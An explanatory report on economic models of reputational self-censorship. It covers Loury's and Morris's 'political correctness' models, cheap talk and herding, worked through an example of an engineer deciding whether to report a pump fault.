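# Why honest advisers withhold true warnings: political-correctness and bad-reputation models

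## The problem: a true warning that a biased adviser would also give

Advice is worth less when the listener doubts the adviser's motives. Since the 1990s, economists have studied how this doubt can lead an adviser who is honest, well informed and on the listener's side to withhold a true warning. She knows that a biased adviser would give the same warning, and she does not want to seem biased. Two families of models deal with this problem. In models of "political correctness", a term used here in a narrow technical sense, honest advisers withhold or reverse what they believe. In "bad reputation" models, clients stop seeking advice, so that even an honest mechanic ends up with no customers.

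Suppose an engineer inspects a pump at a chemical plant and finds a real fault. The manager has to decide within the hour whether to stop the line, and he cannot check what she says before then. He also knows that some engineers report faults in everything, perhaps because they like stoppages or because repairs increase their department's budget. If she reports the fault, he will wonder both whether the pump is faulty and whether she is one of those engineers.

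### What one warning does to a reputation

In these models, a *good adviser* wants the decision the listener would want if he knew what she knows. A *biased adviser* wants one particular decision whatever the facts are. In this example, a biased engineer always wants the line stopped. The manager cannot tell which kind of engineer he is facing, so he assigns a probability r that she is good. This probability is her *reputation*.

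He revises r by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence:

new r = r × P(message if good) ÷ [r × P(message if good) + (1 − r) × P(message if biased)]

Suppose that r starts at 0.8 and that one pump in five has a fault. A good engineer detects every fault and reports truthfully. A biased engineer reports a fault in four inspections out of five, whatever the state of the pump, and passes the rest to keep up appearances. Out of 100 inspections, good engineers carry out 80 and report 16 faults, while biased engineers carry out 20 and also report 16. A fault report therefore comes from a good engineer only half the time, so making one lowers an engineer's reputation r from 0.8 to 0.5. Good engineers give 64 of the 68 all-clears, so an all-clear raises r to 0.94.

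We can call the fault report the *suspect message* because biased advisers send it more often than good ones. Sending it therefore lowers an adviser's reputation, and the manager who thinks less of the adviser is reasoning correctly from what he knows.

Her warning raises his estimate that the pump is faulty from 20% to 60%, but it also weakens her next warning. Suppose she finds a fault in another pump next month, and nobody has learned in the meantime whether the first fault was real. She now starts from r = 0.5, and her second warning raises his estimate only to 36%. If she had passed the first pump, the second warning would have raised it to 84%. If he stops the line whenever a fault is more likely than not, she can get only one of the two pumps repaired, and by speaking now she chooses the first. An engineer who thinks the second pump will be the dangerous one therefore has a reason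 other than vanity to keep quiet today. Morris (2001) makes the general point in *Political Correctness* that an adviser who cares only about good decisions will still guard her reputation, because she wants the listener to believe her later. Her *image weight* is how much she values her reputation relative to the present decision.

If somebody opened the first pump and found the fault, the adviser would regain some of her lost reputation, but in Morris's model never all of it.

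Economists more often treat reputation as a force for good conduct. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, begin their survey with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each new customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. In a single sale, the firm earns more from low effort whatever the customer buys, so it slacks and the customer buys the standard product. But if customers see even a small chance that the firm is of a kind that always works hard, a patient firm can work hard until they believe it is, and no equilibrium leaves it earning only about what slacking would bring. The engineer is worse placed than the firm because she builds her reputation by giving the all-clear, whether or not the pump is sound.

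### Loury's three steps

Glenn Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, put the argument into words seven years before Morris put it into equations. Loury, an economist then at Boston University, was writing about communities that watch their members' speech for signs of disloyalty. His argument runs:

1. Within a community, the people most faithful to its values are by and large also the people who most want to stay in good standing.
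2. The community has an established practice of excluding those who speak in ways that offend its values.
3. So when somebody speaks offensively, a listener who knows nothing else about him should raise the odds that he is not faithful to those values.

The conclusion follows because exclusion hurts the faithful more than it hurts Loury's "apostates." The faithful avoid the risk, so the people still willing to say the offensive thing are disproportionately apostates. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the engineers, but biased engineers report more faults because they want the line stopped, whereas apostates speak up more often because they mind exclusion less.

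When some honest advisers stay silent, the others have more reason to do the same. If honest engineers in the pump example suppress half the faults they see, they report 8 faults per 100 inspections, while biased engineers report 16. A fault report then lowers r to one third instead of one half. Each honest engineer who stops reporting faults therefore makes reporting more damaging to the reputations of those who still do.

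Loury's best example is the 1980s campaign to make American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents doubted that selling would help black South Africans. Loury supposes that the presidents most committed to fighting racism also minded the students' disapproval most, so they gave in early. The remaining open opponents were increasingly people whose record showed little interest in the cause, which made it even harder for a committed doubter to speak. Eventually, opposition to the policy became a fair sign of indifference. Loury claims only that universities adopted the policy without a proper debate about its effects, not that the policy was wrong.

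Loury describes an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour and the beliefs fit that behaviour. The listeners' suspicion is accurate given who still speaks, and it makes silence sensible. A speaker cannot escape suspicion by saying that his motives are pure, because a disguised opponent would say the same. Loury's example is the phrase "some of my best friends are…", which now serves mainly to warn the audience of what comes next.

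I find the logic hard to fault given the premises, but the first premise is an empirical claim that Loury asserts without testing. His account of the presidents is also a reconstruction. He has no record of what they privately believed, and he concedes in a note that some well-known liberals, including Clark Kerr and David Riesman, openly opposed divestment. He also says that another of his examples does not quite fit the theory. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech that described too frankly how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler in the 1930s. Nobody thought Jenninger was a Nazi, but Loury suggests that some of his critics wanted him punished anyway, so that real neo-Nazis would not feel freer to talk. People can punish a speaker to deter others without doubting his values, so an outcry is weak evidence that Loury's mechanism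 is at work.

### Other reasons for silence

*Self-censorship* here means withholding or reversing a report one believes true in order to protect one's reputation. An engineer may stay silent for other reasons. She may be unsure whether the mark on the housing is a crack or a scratch. In the models, *accuracy* (γ) is the probability that the adviser's private signal matches the true state, and an adviser with a low γ has less to report. Or the company's lawyers may have forbidden her to discuss the pump. Loury makes this last distinction by contrasting the "iron fist" of repression with the "velvet glove" of a climate in which people choose to hold back, and he thinks the second is the real problem.

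One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the engineer would do if the manager were certain that she was a good adviser. A self-censoring engineer would speak at once, while one who was silent because she doubted the mark or because the lawyers had ordered it would still have that reason. The cases are harder to separate in practice, because Loury's speakers fear ostracism, which is a punishment even without a written rule.

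The manager can't tell these silences apart, and wrongly assuming that engineers report every fault they see can be a large mistake. With the numbers above, if good engineers do report every fault they see, a pump that draws no warning has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If they suppress half, the chance is nearly 12%, so a manager who assumes full reporting underestimates the danger roughly tenfold. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a later restatement, Loury makes the same point about public debate. When candour carries the risk of "being classified" as well as of being refuted, an apparent consensus can stop being evidence of anything.

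### New words for the same thing

People under suspicion often change their wording before they change their message. Morris separates harmless changes from harmful ones by how much the listener can still work out about what the adviser saw, regardless of how polite the words are. If the engineer writes "recommend monitoring" whenever she sees a fault, and the manager knows that this is what she means, he loses no information. If she writes it for the 20 faulty pumps in a hundred and also for 60 sound ones, he does lose information, because he can infer only a one in four chance of a fault, compared with the one in five he would have assumed without reading it.

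Harmless rewording protects the speaker only if biased people won't use the new phrase. Loury argues that they sometimes won't, because certain political terms are so distasteful to the other side that nobody outside the camp would adopt them. Using those terms is therefore a fairly reliable sign of which side the speaker is on. The engineer can't rely on this, because a colleague who wants every line stopped will write "recommend monitoring" once he learns that the manager reads it as "fault", and the manager will then suspect anyone who uses the new phrase. She can then be vague, which loses information, or be plain and be suspected of bias.

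Loury thinks that vagueness is often deliberate. A speaker who says "disadvantaged minorities" when he means non-white groups other than Asians avoids an awkward question about poor Vietnamese immigrants, and each listener can fill in the meaning he prefers. A speaker can also choose words that only part of the audience will understand, as when a politician uses a code word that only his supporters recognise. Whether a rewording does harm therefore depends on whether the person who has to make the decision understands it. The pump keeps running if the engineer's workshop understands her phrase but the manager doesn't.

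### How the models got to the honest adviser

The engineer's report is *cheap talk*, the economists' term for messages that bring the sender no direct penalty or reward and that nobody can check when they are sent. Every model of cheap talk has an equilibrium called *babbling*, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. If the manager ignores every report, the engineer may as well choose what to write by tossing a coin, and if she does, he is right to ignore her. So the question is always whether there is also an equilibrium in which messages carry some information.

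Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's by a known amount. They found that she reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that, if the two coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better as their preferences get closer. Suppose wear on the pump is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The manager wants to spend an amount on maintenance equal to the wear, the engineer always wants 0.1 more than that, and each loses the square of the distance between the amount spent and the amount they want. She can't credibly report exact figures, because if he believed them she would add 0.1 to each. But she can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and he responds by spending the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a wear of exactly 0.3 she wants 0.4, which is equally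 far from both amounts, so on either side of 0.3 she prefers the honest report. With a bias of 0.1, she can't credibly divide the values into more than two ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which her report tells him nothing about the wear.

Reputation plays no part in this, since the manager knows exactly how biased the engineer is. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, made the adviser's motives uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by being reliably accurate and useful over time, and the theory describes when he benefits from exploiting that credibility. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, considered market insiders and financial gurus, and added noise to what the adviser knows. Because honest advisers are sometimes wrong, a false tip may be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can mislead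 investors repeatedly without their ever fully finding him out.

Both models assumed that the good adviser tells the truth. Only the bad one managed his reputation, telling the truth for a while to build it up and then lying to use it. Morris points out that this assumption was harmless in those models because the bad adviser was an enemy who wanted the listener to get every decision wrong. An enemy's lies include both saying "fault" when there is none and saying "no fault" when there is one. Neither report therefore marks an adviser as bad, and a good adviser loses nothing by being honest, even if she cares a great deal about her reputation.

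In his own model, Morris instead gave the bad adviser a bias in a fixed direction, like the engineer who always wants the line stopped, and let the good adviser choose what to say. The message that the bad adviser favors is then suspect even when it is true, so the good adviser has a motive to avoid it. If later decisions matter enough to her, what she says about the present one carries no information.

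## The adviser who fears being thought biased: Morris's two-period model

Morris opens with a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. She is not racist, but racists would give the same advice. The policy maker thinks she probably isn't racist, so he would adjust the policy if she advised against affirmative action. But he would also trust her less on other questions afterwards. If she cares enough about those questions, she will recommend affirmative action. He then has no reason to believe that recommendation from anyone, even a social scientist who means it, so he learns nothing from the advice.

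To find out when this happens, Morris models the relationship as two decisions, one today and one later, with the same adviser and listener.

### The set-up

In this version of the pump example, half of all pumps are faulty and the engineer's inspection is right three times in four (γ = 0.75). She sends the manager either a warning or a reassurance, and he then chooses how far to cut the pump's load, from 0 (full running) to 1 (shutdown). The right setting is 1 for a faulty pump and 0 for a sound one, and his loss is the square of the distance between his setting and the right one. His best setting therefore equals the probability he puts on a fault. If he thinks a fault is 67% likely, he cuts the load by 67%.

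Afterwards everyone learns whether the pump was faulty, and he revises her reputation r in the light of what she said and what turned out to be true. Then the two of them deal with another pump, whose condition has nothing to do with the first one's. Their payoffs over the two decisions are:

good adviser and listener: −x₁(a₁ − ω₁)² − x₂(a₂ − ω₂)²

biased adviser: y₁a₁ + y₂a₂

Here a is the manager's setting, and ω is 1 if the pump is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark today's decision and the later one, and the x's and y's measure how much each decision matters. The biased engineer wants the load cut as far as possible both times.

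Reputation appears in neither payoff, so the good engineer's image weight comes entirely from the ratio x₂/x₁, which we can call the *stakes ratio*.

The manager can't pay the engineer for being right, and he can't commit in advance to a rule for responding to her messages. Morris says that a listener who could do either generally would. He thinks the model fits public debate best, but that it also fits relationships in which people often do neither, such as an editor's with a referee or an investor's with a financial adviser. The model also assumes that the engineer can't prove what she saw. This assumption matters a great deal, and a later section drops it.

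### Solving the later decision first

When the later pump comes up, the engineer has no future left to protect. A good engineer therefore reports what she saw, and a biased one warns whatever she saw. (Babbling is possible here too, as in any cheap-talk model. Morris sets it aside for this last decision, because if the manager were going to ignore her later, her reputation would be worth nothing today.)

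Only a good engineer ever gives a reassurance at this stage, so the manager takes it at face value and puts the chance of a fault at 1 − γ, or 25%. A warning might come from either kind, and by Bayes' rule he puts the chance of a fault at

(1 − r + rγ) ÷ (2 − r)

which rises with her reputation. From this one can work out the loss that a good engineer expects him to suffer on the later pump, per unit of stakes. With γ = 0.75 it comes to 0.1875 + 0.125 × [(1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)]².

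| Reputation r at the later decision | Chance of a fault after a warning | Expected loss if she is in fact good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 0.1910 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.1925 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.2014 |
| close to 0 | 50% | 0.2188 |

The range in the last column is narrow. The manager does only about a sixth worse with an honest engineer he hardly trusts than with one he trusts completely, because he still believes her reassurances. With no adviser, he would lose 0.25. In this model, a good reputation raises the manager's belief in a warning by only a few percentage points, which limits how much a good engineer will give up today to protect it.

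### Why the biased adviser warns more often

If today's messages about the pump carry any information, the biased engineer must be warning more often than the good one, which makes the warning the suspect message. If biased engineers reported honestly today, as good ones do, the manager would learn nothing about the sender from a warning, so warning would not hurt the sender's reputation. But a biased engineer will always warn when it doesn't hurt her reputation, so she would not report honestly. If biased engineers warned less often than good ones, a warning would improve the sender's reputation as well as getting the load cut, so every biased engineer would want to send one, and they would no longer warn less often. Morris derives which message is suspect from what each kind of adviser wants, so he does not have to assume that some opinion is offensive, as an account based on social norms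 would.

How much more often she warns depends on her own concern for the future. If she weights the two decisions equally (y₁ = y₂), she warns every time. Take that case, let good engineers report honestly, and start from r = 0.8. Out of 100 inspections, the counts are:

| | Faulty pumps | Sound pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Good engineers warn | 30 | 10 |
| Good engineers reassure | 10 | 30 |
| Biased engineers warn | 10 | 10 |

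Of the 60 warnings, 40 concern a faulty pump, so the chance of a fault after a warning is 67%. Of the 40 reassurances, 10 concern a faulty pump, so the chance of a fault after a reassurance is 25%.

The columns give the engineer's reputation, r, after each message and outcome. Good engineers send 30 of the 40 warnings that prove true, so a true warning lowers r from 0.8 to 0.75. They send 10 of the 20 that prove false, so a false warning lowers r to 0.5. All reassurances come from good engineers, so any reassurance raises r to 1.

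The true warning lowers her reputation because her inspection is imperfect. A good engineer misses a quarter of the faulty pumps, while a biased engineer, who condemns everything, misses none. Biased engineers therefore send a disproportionate share of the warnings that prove right. If inspections were perfect (γ = 1), both kinds would warn about every faulty pump, so a true warning would no longer lower her reputation. Morris notes that in that case an equilibrium in which every adviser tells the truth always exists, provided she cares enough about the later decision, because the manager can treat anyone whose message proves wrong as certainly biased.

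In Morris's model, an engineer who passes a pump that then fails ends up with a perfect reputation. The manager is judging only whether she is biased towards warning, and passing the pump shows that she isn't. He already knows exactly how competent she is, so a mistake can't make her look incompetent. Real advisers are penalised for such mistakes, which gives them a motive to warn that the model leaves out.

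These features are not special to the example. Morris's Proposition 1 covers every equilibrium in which today's message carries information, including those in which the good adviser sometimes lies:

- The good adviser always reassures when she sees no hazard, and she warns at least some of the time when she sees one.
- The biased adviser warns more often than the good adviser.
- A warning lowers the adviser's reputation and a reassurance raises it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

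The proposition also ranks the four possible outcomes by their effect on her reputation. A reassurance that proves wrong leaves her reputation at least as high as one that proves right. If good engineers sometimes hide the faults they see and biased engineers never do, then passing a bad pump is stronger evidence that an engineer is good than passing a sound pump is.

Morris adds that an adviser's concern for reputation can destroy information but can't bias the listener's decisions on average. In the example, the manager's average setting is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as if he had no adviser, and it stays at 0.5 in every equilibrium. When good engineers hide faults, he knows they do this and discounts their reassurances, so he is left uninformed but doesn't underestimate the risk of faults on average.

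### When full honesty fails

A good engineer faces a dilemma only when she sees a fault. If she sees none, telling the truth helps both the decision and her reputation. In this example, r is still 0.8, and the manager is assumed to expect good engineers to be honest.

If she warns him, he cuts the load by 67%, and his expected loss, given what she knows, is 0.1944. If she falsely reassures him, he cuts it by only 25%, and his expected loss is 0.4375. The lie therefore raises his expected loss by 0.2431 per unit of today's stakes.

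In return, the lie raises her reputation to 1, which makes the expected loss on the later pump 0.1875. If she warns, the warning has a 75% chance of proving true, which leaves her reputation at r = 0.75, and a 25% chance of proving false, which leaves it at 0.5. Weighting the losses in the table by those chances gives an expected loss of 0.1947. The lie therefore reduces the expected later loss by 0.0072 per unit of later stakes.

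She stays honest as long as the cost is at least as large as the saving, which means as long as

x₂ ÷ x₁ ≤ 0.2431 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 34

Full honesty fails once the later decision matters more than about 34 times as much as today's. Morris gives the formula for this threshold and plots its values as a curve. The figures here were calculated for this report from his formulas, with γ = 0.75 and a biased adviser who weights both decisions equally. The same calculation at other levels of reputation gives the following thresholds.

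| Reputation r today | Honesty fails above a stakes ratio of about |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 240 |

As the later decision grows in importance, the engineer with the worst reputation is the first to lie. At r = 0.2, a warning moves the manager's belief only from 50% to 53%, while a reassurance would clear her name completely. At r = 0.95, one warning can hardly hurt her reputation. As r falls towards zero, the threshold falls only to 6, so with this accuracy no good engineer would lie for the sake of a later decision that matters five times as much as the current one.

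Those are high thresholds. If the two decisions matter about equally, a good adviser can tell the truth at any reputation. Morris's result applies only when the second decision matters much more than the first. The adviser's accuracy changes the threshold less than one might expect. At r = 0.8, the threshold is about 31 for an engineer who is right 60% of the time and 42 for one who is right 90% of the time.

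The biased engineer's patience changes it more. If she cares ten times as much about the later decision as about today's, she sometimes reports honestly to build her reputation. At r = 0.8, with good engineers still honest, she warns about only 29% of the pumps that look sound to her. Morris plots her behaviour for these weights and finds that she lies most when her reputation is very low or very high, because one report then hardly changes it. Since she now gives many reassurances, a reassurance no longer proves that its sender is good, and a good engineer gains less by sending a false one. The threshold at r = 0.8 therefore rises from 34 to about 95.

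### From some lies to no information

Past the threshold, it is no longer an equilibrium for good engineers to report every fault they see, but they may still report some. Morris's Proposition 2 therefore involves two thresholds. If the stakes ratio is below the honesty threshold, an equilibrium with full honesty exists. Above a second threshold, which may be higher, every equilibrium is babbling, so the manager learns nothing about the pump or the engineer from today's message.

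Morris proves by contradiction that the second threshold exists. Suppose the later decision matters enormously and messages today still carry some information. A good engineer who sees a fault must then be willing to warn at least sometimes. Because today's pump hardly matters to her, she will do so only if a warning barely harms her reputation, which requires good and biased engineers to behave almost identically. But then the manager has little reason to suspect a warning, and he will believe it. A biased engineer can therefore get the load cut with almost no harm to her reputation, so she will warn every time. A good engineer doesn't warn every time, which contradicts the claim that the two behave almost identically.

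The proof shows that such a threshold exists but locates it only roughly. At r = 0.8, its bound guarantees babbling only when the stakes ratio exceeds about 1,500, so partial honesty might still be possible at ratios between 34 and about 1,500.

In this example, partial honesty doesn't seem to survive above a stakes ratio of 34. Suppose good engineers report only half the faults they see. A warning then puts the chance of a fault at 62.5% instead of 67%, and a reassurance puts it at 42% instead of 25%. The manager reacts less to either message, so a false reassurance does less harm today. Lying also protects the engineer's reputation more, because a warning that proves true lowers r to 0.6 and one that proves false lowers it to 0.33. A good engineer therefore prefers to lie once the stakes ratio passes about 7.5, well below the 34 at which full honesty fails. None of the other degrees of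 honesty checked survives above 34 either (again by this text's arithmetic). For these numbers the two thresholds coincide, which Proposition 2 allows, and the engineer's report goes from fully honest to worthless at a single point.

With the same figures, a stakes ratio below 34 does not guarantee honesty. At a ratio of 7.5 there are at least three equilibria: full honesty, half-honesty and babbling. Which one the adviser and manager end up in depends on what the manager expects.

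### Why the wish to stand out defeats itself

When good advisers care more about their reputation, they have a stronger reason to distinguish themselves from biased ones, yet the manager becomes unable to tell the two kinds apart at all. This is surprising because in many economic models a stronger wish to stand out makes it easier to do so. For example, a strong student can take a hard degree that a weak student would find too painful, and the more she wants to stand out, the more effort she will bear.

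The difference is that a false reassurance does less harm when good engineers lie more often, whereas a hard degree gets no easier when more people take one. The engineer's lie does harm only because the manager believes her and leaves a faulty pump running, and the more often good engineers lie, the less he believes them. In the example, the loss from a lie is 0.2431 when good engineers are fully honest and 0.0955 when they report half the faults they see. Morris calls this an endogenously decreasing cost of signalling.

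With a stakes ratio of 40, if the manager expects honesty, a good engineer who sees a fault loses 0.2431 by lying today and gains 40 × 0.0072, or 0.289, later. She shares his goals, and she lies because on balance it helps him. But the manager can work this out too. Once he expects good engineers to pass every pump, a warning can come only from a biased engineer, so he learns nothing about the pump from it and the sender's reputation is ruined. A biased engineer then has no reason to warn either, because she would lose her reputation without getting him to cut the load. Every engineer therefore passes every pump, and doing so no longer sets good engineers apart from biased ones, which was their reason for lying.

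Wolitzky (2024) summarises the argument in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture slides. If the two types of adviser sent different messages, each would choose whichever message improved her reputation. His version assumes that both types care much more about the later decision. Morris's proposition requires a weaker assumption, since it holds however little the biased adviser cares about her future. Wolitzky also contrasts the model with older ones that assume a concern for reputation from the start, by having a market pay advisers for seeming able.

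The manager could avoid this problem by letting the engineer set the load herself. Running a pump that she believes to be faulty does real damage however cynical the manager has become, whereas the harm from a lie fades as the manager stops believing her. Morris notes that a good adviser could then separate herself from a biased one by choosing a low enough setting. The manager would know whom to trust, but the pump would be badly run. Advisers who value telling the truth for its own sake would also still mind lying to a cynical manager. A later section shows that suspicion running in both directions can remove the motive to lie.

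### Longer relationships

Most advisers expect to give advice more than twice, and a long career gives an honest adviser time to earn her reputation back. A stakes ratio of 34 is therefore not equivalent to a career with 34 more decisions in it.

Suppose the engineer will inspect pumps for ever, all of them matter equally, and biased engineers are so impatient that they always warn. A good engineer who warns today loses some reputation, but she clears her name for good the first time she sees a sound pump and says so. That will happen on half of all inspections, so on average she will send only one more warning under suspicion first. A lie today would only clear her name sooner. Under squared loss, it would add at least 0.19 to her loss today and cut her later losses by at most 0.06, however patient she is, so she tells the truth. An engineer with a hundred equally important pumps ahead of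 her therefore has less reason to lie than one with a single later pump that matters a hundred times as much.

Morris shows that honesty is still not guaranteed. A good adviser with a very low reputation would lie under some ways of measuring the listener's losses, however patient she is. This requires the listener to gain more by moving from an even guess to a belief that is right three times in four than he loses by moving from an even guess to a belief that is wrong three times in four. Squared loss doesn't meet this condition at any level of accuracy, so the counterexample needs a listener whose losses are measured differently from the manager's. It refutes the general claim that long relationships cure the problem, but it doesn't show how often they fail to.

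Morris's more useful result for long relationships applies when the importance of decisions varies from one period to the next. He looks at equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation and the importance of the current decision, and a better reputation is always worth more. He proves that at least one such equilibrium exists, and that in every one the adviser babbles whenever the current decision is unimportant enough to the listener. An engineer with a mixed workload may say nothing useful about minor pumps for years and keep her credibility for a major one.

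Morris proves existence by constructing an equilibrium in which the adviser gives uninformative advice about everything except one rare kind of decision. The rarer that kind is, the easier it is to keep her honest about it, because she will seldom have another chance to use her reputation. He also sets aside some stranger equilibria in which a good adviser may prefer a lower reputation. This can happen if biased advisers lie more as their reputation improves, because a listener can then rely more on advice from someone of middling reputation. He gives no general description of what happens over an infinite horizon.

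*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), a paper on experts who avoid proposing risky options, cites work by Klein and Mylovanov in which long-run career incentives counteract short-run distortions of this kind. In Cho's *Multiple Advisors with Reputation*, the listener has two advisers who know each other's type but see the state imperfectly. Even with a second adviser, a strong concern for reputation makes a good adviser lie sometimes in the first period, whichever type the other adviser is.

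### What the listener gains and loses by judging his adviser

The manager might do better not to judge advisers by what they say, since doing so can silence the honest ones. Morris tests this by comparing his model with one in which a different manager, who has the same preferences but doesn't know what happened today, makes the later decision. The engineer's reputation then stays at r whatever she says, so she has no reason to protect it. The two cases differ in three ways.

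The *discipline effect* is the improvement in the biased adviser's behaviour. A biased engineer who weights both decisions equally does not improve, because she always warns. The one who cares ten times as much about the later decision warns far less often about sound pumps, which removes about two thirds of the harm that biased engineers do to today's decision.

The *sorting effect* is what the manager learns about his engineer in time for the later decision. If good engineers report honestly and biased ones always warn, it lowers his expected loss on the later pump from 0.2083 to 0.2058. (These figures are higher than those in the earlier table because they allow for the chance that she is biased.) More discipline means less sorting, because a biased engineer who behaves well today reveals less about her bias. When she cares ten times as much about the later decision, the gain from sorting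 shrinks to about a tenth. *Good Lies* (2019) reaches a related conclusion in another two-period model. It finds that some misreporting can be better for the listener than none, because it leads to better-informed decisions later, but only if the lies are more likely to come from biased experts.

The *political correctness effect* is the harm done when good advisers lie to protect their reputations. It is the only one of the three effects that hurts the manager. When it leads to babbling, it also eliminates the other two, because he can't sort or discipline advisers whose messages all look alike.

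Any of the effects can dominate, and in the example a small change in the stakes ratio reverses the result. Take r = 0.8 and a biased engineer who weights both decisions equally, and suppose the pair play the honest equilibrium whenever there is one. At a stakes ratio of 33, judging the engineer reduces the manager's expected loss by 33 × 0.0025, or about 0.08 per unit of today's stakes. At a ratio of 35, the later decision matters too much for an honest equilibrium to exist, so she babbles. He learns nothing about her, and his expected loss on today's pump rises from 0.2083 to 0.25, so judging her now increases his loss by about 0.04.

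The damage is limited because babbling is certain only when today's decision is unimportant relative to the later one. Morris remarks that reputational concerns therefore have an impact "exactly when they are least costly." At a stakes ratio of 34, today's decision about the pump accounts for about 3% of the total stakes of the two decisions. At r = 0.2, where honesty fails at a ratio of about 7, it accounts for about 12%.

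In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) used the same point to explain why political correctness might be common in universities. He cited the old joke, which he tentatively credited to Bernard Shaw, that academic disputes are so heated because so little is at stake.

But "unimportant" means unimportant compared with what comes later. A faulty pump that could injure several people counts as a minor matter to an engineer who expects to be asked next year about a reactor that could kill thousands, and she may approve the pump so that the manager will listen to her about the reactor. The calculation also includes only losses that she and the manager share. If her later advice would not protect the people near today's pump, they suffer all the harm from her silence and get none of the benefit.

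## When the result weakens or reverses: other suspicions, other motives

The engineer in Morris's model hides a fault because the manager suspects her of only one thing, wanting to stop the line. He knows how good her inspections are and that nobody wants the line kept running at any cost. Real listeners suspect advisers of several things at once, and real advisers have motives that the model leaves out. Adding some of these suspicions and motives to the model lets the honest engineer report the fault, while adding others gives her a new reason to lie.

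### Suspicion that runs both ways

Suppose the biased engineer is like the enemy in the older models by Sobel and by Benabou and Laroque, and reports the opposite of what she finds. With r = 0.8 and the same pumps and inspections as before, a report that proves right raises r to 0.92 and one that proves wrong lowers it to 0.57, whichever message she sent, so a good engineer has no reason to hide a fault.

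Morris gets the same result with two kinds of biased adviser who pull in opposite directions. He gives no figures, but the pump example can supply them. Say that 60% of engineers are good, 20% always warn and 20% always reassure. Out of 200 inspections, the counts are:

| | Faulty pumps | Sound pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Good engineers warn | 45 | 15 |
| Engineers who always warn | 20 | 20 |
| Good engineers reassure | 15 | 45 |
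| Engineers who always reassure | 20 | 20 |

Good engineers send 45 of the 65 warnings that prove true, so a true warning raises r from 0.60 to 0.69. They send 15 of the 35 that prove false, so a false warning lowers r to 0.43. The figures for reassurances are the same. An engineer who sees a fault can expect r to end up at about 0.63 if she reports it and 0.49 if she hides it. Honesty now helps both the decision and her reputation, whereas in the one-sided case even a true warning hurt her reputation.

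This protection may not last. Once an engineer has warned, the manager knows that she isn't the type who always reassures, so he can now suspect only a bias towards warning. If her warning proves true, she starts the next inspection with r = 0.69 and faces the one-sided problem of the previous section, where honesty would fail above a stakes ratio of about 20. Morris doesn't follow the case this far, because he holds the value of a reputation fixed when he varies the kind of bias. The example also works only if the two suspicions are about equally strong. The later section on AI developers covers unequal suspicions.

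Morris warns that the result is "very sensitive to the two-signal assumption." Suppose the pump is equally likely to be sound, worn or failing. The engineer's inspection is right three times in four, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to show either of the other two conditions. The biased engineers always say "failing" or always say "sound". If good engineers report honestly, only they ever say "worn", so that report raises r to 1 whatever the pump's true condition. A report of "failing" leaves r at 0.69 if it proves right and at 0.27 if it proves wrong. An engineer who finds a failing pump can therefore appear unbiased by calling it worn. This lie is also smaller than calling the pump sound, so it does less damage today.

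The same goes for an engineer who finds a sound pump, so reports cluster in the middle and the manager hears "worn" about pumps in all three conditions. Morris compares this with Bernheim's model of conformity, in which people with moderate tastes converge on a single standard of behaviour so that nobody takes them for extremists. Biased advisers can conform too. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), a paper on panels of experts, cites work by Levit and Tsoy on how a common recommendation can conceal an expert's conflict of interest.

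### An adviser who hates lying, and one who is never wrong

A lie does less harm as the manager stops believing the engineer, but if she dislikes lying in itself, that dislike doesn't shrink with his belief. Morris says only that this makes good advisers more likely to separate themselves from biased ones, but the earlier figures suggest how strong the dislike would have to be. At r = 0.8 and a stakes ratio of 40, a false reassurance did 0.243 of harm today and prevented 0.289 later. A dislike of lying worth 0.046 on the same scale would be enough to make honesty an equilibrium again.

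A mild dislike of lying would not get rid of the bad equilibrium. If the manager expects good engineers to pass every pump and assumes that any engineer who warns is biased, a single warning adds about 1.1 to a good engineer's later losses. She would speak up alone only if her dislike of lying exceeded that. For comparison, the manager's expected loss on today's pump with no advice is 0.25. A mild dislike of lying therefore helps mainly where people already expect candour.

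Perfect inspections restore honesty, as noted in the previous section, but nearly perfect ones don't come close to doing so. When an engineer is right 99 times in 100, good engineers still occasionally give false reassurance and engineers who always warn never do, so passing a bad pump still shows that she isn't biased. With r = 0.8 and biased engineers who always warn, honesty fails above a stakes ratio of about 64, compared with 34 when she is right three times in four. Only at exactly 100% would no honest engineer give a false reassurance. The manager may then conclude from one that she is biased, although a false reassurance would be an odd sign of bias towards warning. Few people who forecast hazards are anywhere near that accurate, so this exception has little practical importance.

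### The fear of looking incompetent

So far the manager has known how able the engineer is. Much of the literature on reputation instead treats the adviser's ability as uncertain, and either assumes she is known to be unbiased or leaves bias aside. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

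Scharfstein and Stein's model has two managers who decide one after the other. Each is either smart, with a useful signal about the investment, or dumb, with a worthless one, and neither knows which type they are. The model includes the assumption that smart managers tend to get the same signal. If the second manager contradicts the first, the market concludes that at least one of them is probably dumb, so the second manager agrees with the first whatever her own signal was.

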